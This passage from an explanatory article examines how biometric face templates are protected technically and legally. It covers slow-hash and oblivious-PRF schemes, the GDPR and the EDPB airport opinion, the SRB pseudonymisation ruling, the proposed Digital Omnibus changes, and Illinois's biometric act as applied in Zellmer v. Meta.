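Websites protect weak passwords with deliberately slow hashes. *Unforgettable Fuzzy Extractor* (Kurbatov, Zakharov and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to recovering the keys to digital wallets from biometrics and other easily guessed secrets. It adds a computing task to each attempt and sets the task's difficulty by the cost of an attack. Its authors work for companies that develop such technology. A slow hash helps little when the false match rate is high. If a thief needed only 25 attempts and each took a minute, he would finish in less than half an hour. At a rate of one in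 a million, the attempts would take nearly two years of computing at the same speed, although he could divide the work among many machines.

*May the Force not Be with you* (Boldyreva, Mohan and Tang, 2025) describes a protocol, tested on irises, that resists guessing even after a thief has broken into the server that stores the biometric data. It uses an oblivious pseudorandom function, which lets one party apply a secret key to another party's input without seeing the input. If the key is kept on a different machine, the thief has to contact that machine for every guess, and its operator can limit the number of attempts. A thief who also stole the key could again guess offline.

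## Does the law treat a template as sensitive data?

Whether the law protects a template depends on which of its properties the law uses as the test, and reversibility is only one possible test. In the European Union, a template counts as sensitive because it can single out a person, and regulators also consider who holds the key to it. In the United States, a federal appeals court decided in 2024 that Illinois's biometric privacy act did not cover Facebook's face embeddings of a non-user. The evidence included a Facebook manager's statement that nobody could reverse-engineer the embeddings.

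### How the GDPR classifies a template

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identified or identifiable person. A person is identifiable if someone could identify them by means that people are reasonably likely to use.

Biometric data are a narrower group. Article 4(14) defines them as personal data that result from specific technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, and that allow or confirm the person's unique identification. Anna's template meets this definition, whether or not anyone can turn it back into a picture, because a network computed it from her face and the office door uses it to confirm that she is Anna.

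Article 9 prohibits the processing of biometric data "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person" unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. The rule usually does not cover ordinary photographs, because a photograph becomes biometric data only when software processes it in a way that allows unique identification. An employer who keeps Anna's photo in a staff directory therefore faces fewer restrictions than one who deletes the photo and keeps her template. Some vendors present deletion of the photo as the main safeguard, although the law generally restricts the template more.

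The ban seems to cover a door that only checks a claimed identity, though an operator might object that such a door doesn't identify anyone. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a draft from the body in which member states' governments negotiate laws, counts both one-to-many identification and one-to-one verification as functions of biometric data. It also adds an exception for some kinds of verification, which would be pointless if the ban didn't already cover verification.

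The word "unique" is harder to apply, because matching software only produces scores and the GDPR sets no limit on false match rates. An ArcFace template clearly allows identification, while the CLIP vectors in George and colleagues' tests did so far less reliably. A company that uses CLIP vectors to look for forged documents could argue that the vectors identify people too poorly to count. Its better argument is that it isn't trying to identify anyone, because the ban covers biometric data only when it is processed for that purpose.

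Article 9 separately covers data that reveal racial or ethnic origin. Rubab and colleagues were able to search templates by ethnicity using a typed description, so a template might be sensitive on this ground too, even if its holder never uses it for recognition.

### The airport opinion

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, has considered where operators should keep templates and keys. The French regulator had asked it about airports and airlines that use face recognition to move passengers along faster. The EDPB's *Opinion 11/2024 on the use of facial recognition* (2024), adopted on 23 May, deals with four checkpoints, which Riehle, in *EDPB Opinion on Facial Recognition Technology at Airports*, lists as security, baggage drop, boarding and the lounge. It compares four ways of storing a passenger's template:

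| Where the template is | Who controls access | Compatible with the GDPR rules examined? |
|---|---|---|
| On the passenger's own device | The passenger | Yes, with safeguards |
| In a central database, encrypted | The passenger, who alone holds the key | Yes, with safeguards |
| On a central server at the airport | The airport operator | No |
| In the cloud, encrypted | The airline or its cloud provider | No |

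According to Passenger Terminal Today, the EDPB found that central storage can't satisfy the duty of data protection by design and by default when passengers don't hold the key. Such storage also breaches the duty of security if the operator takes only the measures described in the EDPB's opinion. Better technology might therefore fix the security problem but not the design problem.

This matters for homomorphic encryption, which keeps the gallery unreadable to a thief who breaks into the matching server. But if the airport holds the decryption key, the passenger still has no control over the template. The EDPB is concerned about the operator as well as the thief. Balajawahar (2024) describes the feared harms as excessive identification and tracking by the service provider, through either gradual expansion of the system or unauthorised access. Pearl Cohen's *EDPB Opinion on Facial Recognition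 in Airports* adds that less invasive measures were available.

The second arrangement in the table doesn't fully protect templates either. Someone has to use the passenger's key at the gate, and unless the comparison runs on encrypted data, the airport's machine briefly holds the decrypted template. An intruder who controls that machine could copy the templates of people passing through, but not those of everyone enrolled.

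The EDPB did not examine whether the airports had a legal basis for the processing, such as valid consent. Its opinion covers only processing for passenger convenience, so it doesn't settle what a border agency may do. But Anna's employer has the same duties of security and data protection by design, and would have to explain why it needs a central database for its door when her phone or a card could hold the template.

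### Whether a nameless template is personal data

The GDPR applies only to personal data. An operator might remove the names from its templates, give the templates to a supplier, and argue that the supplier holds no personal data. The ruling in EDPS v SRB on 4 September 2025 gives this argument some support, although the case did not involve faces.

The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular Español. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form, so nobody could attribute a comment to a person without additional information kept elsewhere. Some commenters complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, that the SRB hadn't told them about Deloitte. The EDPS agreed, but the EU's General Court then annulled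 that decision.

The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) set aside the General Court's ruling. Its press release explains two points that matter for templates:

- Pseudonymised data are not personal data "in all cases and for every person". If the pseudonymisation effectively prevents a recipient from identifying anyone, the data may not be personal for that recipient.
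- The duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on whether the organisation collecting the data can identify them. The SRB had this duty whatever Deloitte could or couldn't do.

The judges sent the case back to the General Court. The ruling interprets the data protection regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* points out that the GDPR defines personal data and pseudonymisation the same way.

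According to the judgment, as quoted in PPC Land's *Court clarifies personal data definition in pseudonymized transfers*, a recipient's means of identifying someone don't count if the risk of identification is insignificant in reality because identification is prohibited by law or impossible in practice. The Council's draft treats identification as impossible in practice if, for example, it would take a disproportionate effort in time, cost and labour.

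Plain templates are hard to treat as anonymous under this test. Deloitte would normally have needed the SRB's records to find out who wrote a comment. A template can be linked to a person without such records, since any photograph of Anna run through the same network will match it. A supplier that runs the network for Anna's gym therefore has most of what it needs to identify her. The search takes a fraction of a second, so the main effort is collecting labelled photographs, which is hardly disproportionate when the gym's members have public profiles.

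The ruling is more useful to a company that stores encrypted templates without the key, or that runs one server in a multiparty computation and holds a single random share. Such a company may have no realistic way to identify anybody. The gym can still identify its members, so the data remain personal for the gym, and it can't withhold information from its members on the grounds that the supplier can't identify them.

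A judgment that templates are anonymous may also stop being correct as attacks improve. PolyProtect's designers argued that nobody could invert its codes, but a better solver, given the keys, later inverted most of the codes made with random keys. A company that had classed such codes as anonymous would have to reconsider. Even if a legal ban on identifying people restrains a supplier, it won't stop someone who steals the supplier's data.

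### The proposal to narrow the definition

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, which would have written a version of this approach into the GDPR. Mondaq's *The EU Digital Omnibus Regulation* quotes the first of three new sentences, and the Council of European Dentists (2026) quotes the other two. In short:

1. Information about a person is not necessarily personal data for everyone just because somebody can identify that person.
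2. It is not personal for an organisation that can't identify the person with the means it is reasonably likely to use.
3. It doesn't become personal for that organisation merely because a later recipient might be able to identify the person.

*EU Digital Omnibus*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes the first sentence as an attempt to capture a decade of Court of Justice rulings. The EDPB and the EDPS disagreed with the Commission in a joint opinion of 10 February 2026, covered in Privacy World's *Towards a Contextual Concept of Personal Data Under the GDPR* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* quotes the head of the EDPS, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, as saying the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". Both bodies also opposed letting the Commission decide which pseudonymised data cease to be personal,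 according to SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus*.

For templates, the third sentence would matter most. If a storage company holds the gym's templates but has no access to the recognition network, the templates might not be personal data for that company, even if it could later pass them to a firm that runs the network. The Commission's explanatory text says that such a holder would, in principle, fall outside the GDPR. The gym would keep its own duties, but a thief could copy the templates from a company with no GDPR duty to secure them, then look for the network.

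The member states' governments rejected the new definition. Their negotiating position of 21 October 2026 keeps the current one and adds wording on pseudonymisation and on when a person is identifiable, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that the European Parliament should settle its position in February, and that the two sides can then negotiate. Parliament has many proposed amendments to consider, and the campaign group noyb analysed more than 1,000 of those to the privacy rules in its *Ranking* (2026). As of early December 2026, the current definition still applies.

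The Commission also proposed an exception to the Article 9 ban, which has met less resistance than another part of the package. It would allow biometric verification when the person has sole control of the biometric data or of the means needed to check them. The Council's February draft gives two examples: a template stored only on the person's device, and an encrypted template stored by the operator with a key that only the person holds. The EDPB accepted the same two arrangements for airports. The EDPB and EDPS (2026) welcomed the exception, and the governments added safeguards to it in October. If it becomes law, an employer could use it for a door that reads templates from employees' phones, but not for a door like Anna's, where the templates and keys are on the company's server.

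### The Illinois act

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act applies to private companies. Before a company obtains someone's biometric data, it must tell them in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get their written authorisation. It must also publish a schedule for destroying the data no later than three years after its last contact with the person. People can sue a company that violates their rights under the Act.

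The act protects two kinds of data. A "biometric identifier" can be a fingerprint, a voiceprint, a retina or iris scan, or a "scan of hand or face geometry". "Biometric information" is information based on such an identifier and used to identify someone, however a company converts or stores it. Photographs aren't biometric identifiers, and information derived from them isn't biometric information. A claim about a template made from an uploaded photo therefore depends largely on whether processing the photo counts as a scan of face geometry.

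### Zellmer v. Meta

Clayton Zellmer never used Facebook, but friends uploaded photographs of him. Facebook had a feature called Tag Suggestions, which proposed names for the people in a picture. The Ninth Circuit's *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2024), decided on 17 June by the federal appeals court for the western states, describes how it worked:

1. The software looked for faces in a new photo and cropped them.
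2. It centred, turned and scaled each face.
3. It computed a string of numbers from the face, which Facebook called a face signature.
4. It compared the signature with stored templates of the uploader's Facebook connections who had switched on face recognition, then deleted the signature whether or not it matched.

Zellmer sued because Facebook had never asked for his consent. The lower court dismissed this claim because Facebook couldn't get consent from every stranger in a photo. The appeals court rejected that reasoning, since the act protects any person, not just customers. It still ruled for Meta, Facebook's owner, because it concluded that a face signature couldn't identify him.

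The judges read the word "identifier" literally, so the law covers a scan of face geometry only if it can identify a person, whether or not the company uses it to do so. Meta's main evidence was a written statement by Gary McCoy, a Facebook product manager. He said that the numbers reveal nothing about the geometry of the face and don't correspond to features such as the eyes or nose. He also said that a signature "cannot be reverse-engineered", that Facebook doesn't store it, and that non-users are therefore "anonymous to Facebook".

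Zellmer replied that a signature could be used to predict a person's age and sex, that Facebook's software marked his face as recognizable, and that it recorded the position of the face in the photo. The judges found that none of this identified anyone. Knowing someone's sex rules out only about half the population, and Facebook's software had once matched Zellmer to a woman. Zellmer offered nothing else to contradict McCoy, so the judges saw no factual dispute for a trial to resolve.

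McCoy's point about facial features is plausible for a neural network's embedding, but the point about reverse-engineering is much weaker. Researchers had been rebuilding faces from embeddings since 2016, and by 2024 had done so for many networks. Their experiments show that abstract numbers can be reversible, but don't prove that Facebook's signatures were, because they used other companies' and universities' networks. Zellmer's evidence on age and sex also conflicts with the court's statement that nobody could use the numbers "to derive information about a person".

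A signature can identify someone without being turned back into a face. In the last step of Tag Suggestions, Facebook linked a signature to a name by matching it with a stored template. Zellmer remained anonymous because Facebook had no template of his. With one labelled photograph of him, it could have computed a second signature and compared the two. This seems relevant to whether a signature *could* identify him, but the judges didn't discuss it.

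Meta's better argument was that it deleted the signatures. Each one existed for a fraction of a second, so there was almost nothing to steal or compare later. The court didn't decide whether a company "collects" data it deletes immediately, because it had already ruled for Meta.

### How far the ruling reaches

The judges limited their conclusion to "the record before us", so another plaintiff could present inversion or linkage experiments and get a different result. The case did not concern the stored templates of Facebook's users. In an earlier case, Patel v. Facebook (2019), the same court had described creating such templates without consent as the very harm the act was meant to prevent.

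The Ninth Circuit's reading of Illinois law is not final either. In *Facebook Defeats BIPA Face-Scanning Lawsuit*, Goldman (2024) expected litigation under the act to slow down a lot if other courts followed the decision. Otherwise, Goldman thought, a split between courts might require a ruling from the Illinois Supreme Court or the US Supreme Court.

Summaries can make the decision sound broader than it is. Biometric Update's *Scope and contours of BIPA biometric identifiers and information* explains it by saying that nobody could reverse-engineer the signature "to display a face". The court's test was whether the signature could identify a person, and a template can do that without being turned back into a picture.

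The table applies the two laws to records with different technical risks. Only the last Illinois entry is based on a ruling, and the others are inferences from the legal texts.

| Record | What a thief could do with it | GDPR | Illinois act, on the Ninth Circuit's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's plain template, stored with her name | Rebuild a face and find her in other databases | Biometric data | Probably covered, because it identifies her |
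| The same template without a name, held by a supplier with the network | The same, with a photo needed to name her | Very probably biometric data | Depends on proof that it could identify her |
| Encrypted template, held by a supplier without the key | Nothing until the key leaks | Perhaps not personal for the supplier, but personal for the employer | Hard for a plaintiff to prove against the supplier |
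| A non-user's embedding, deleted within a fraction of a second | Almost nothing | Probably biometric data while it exists | Not covered, on Meta's evidence |
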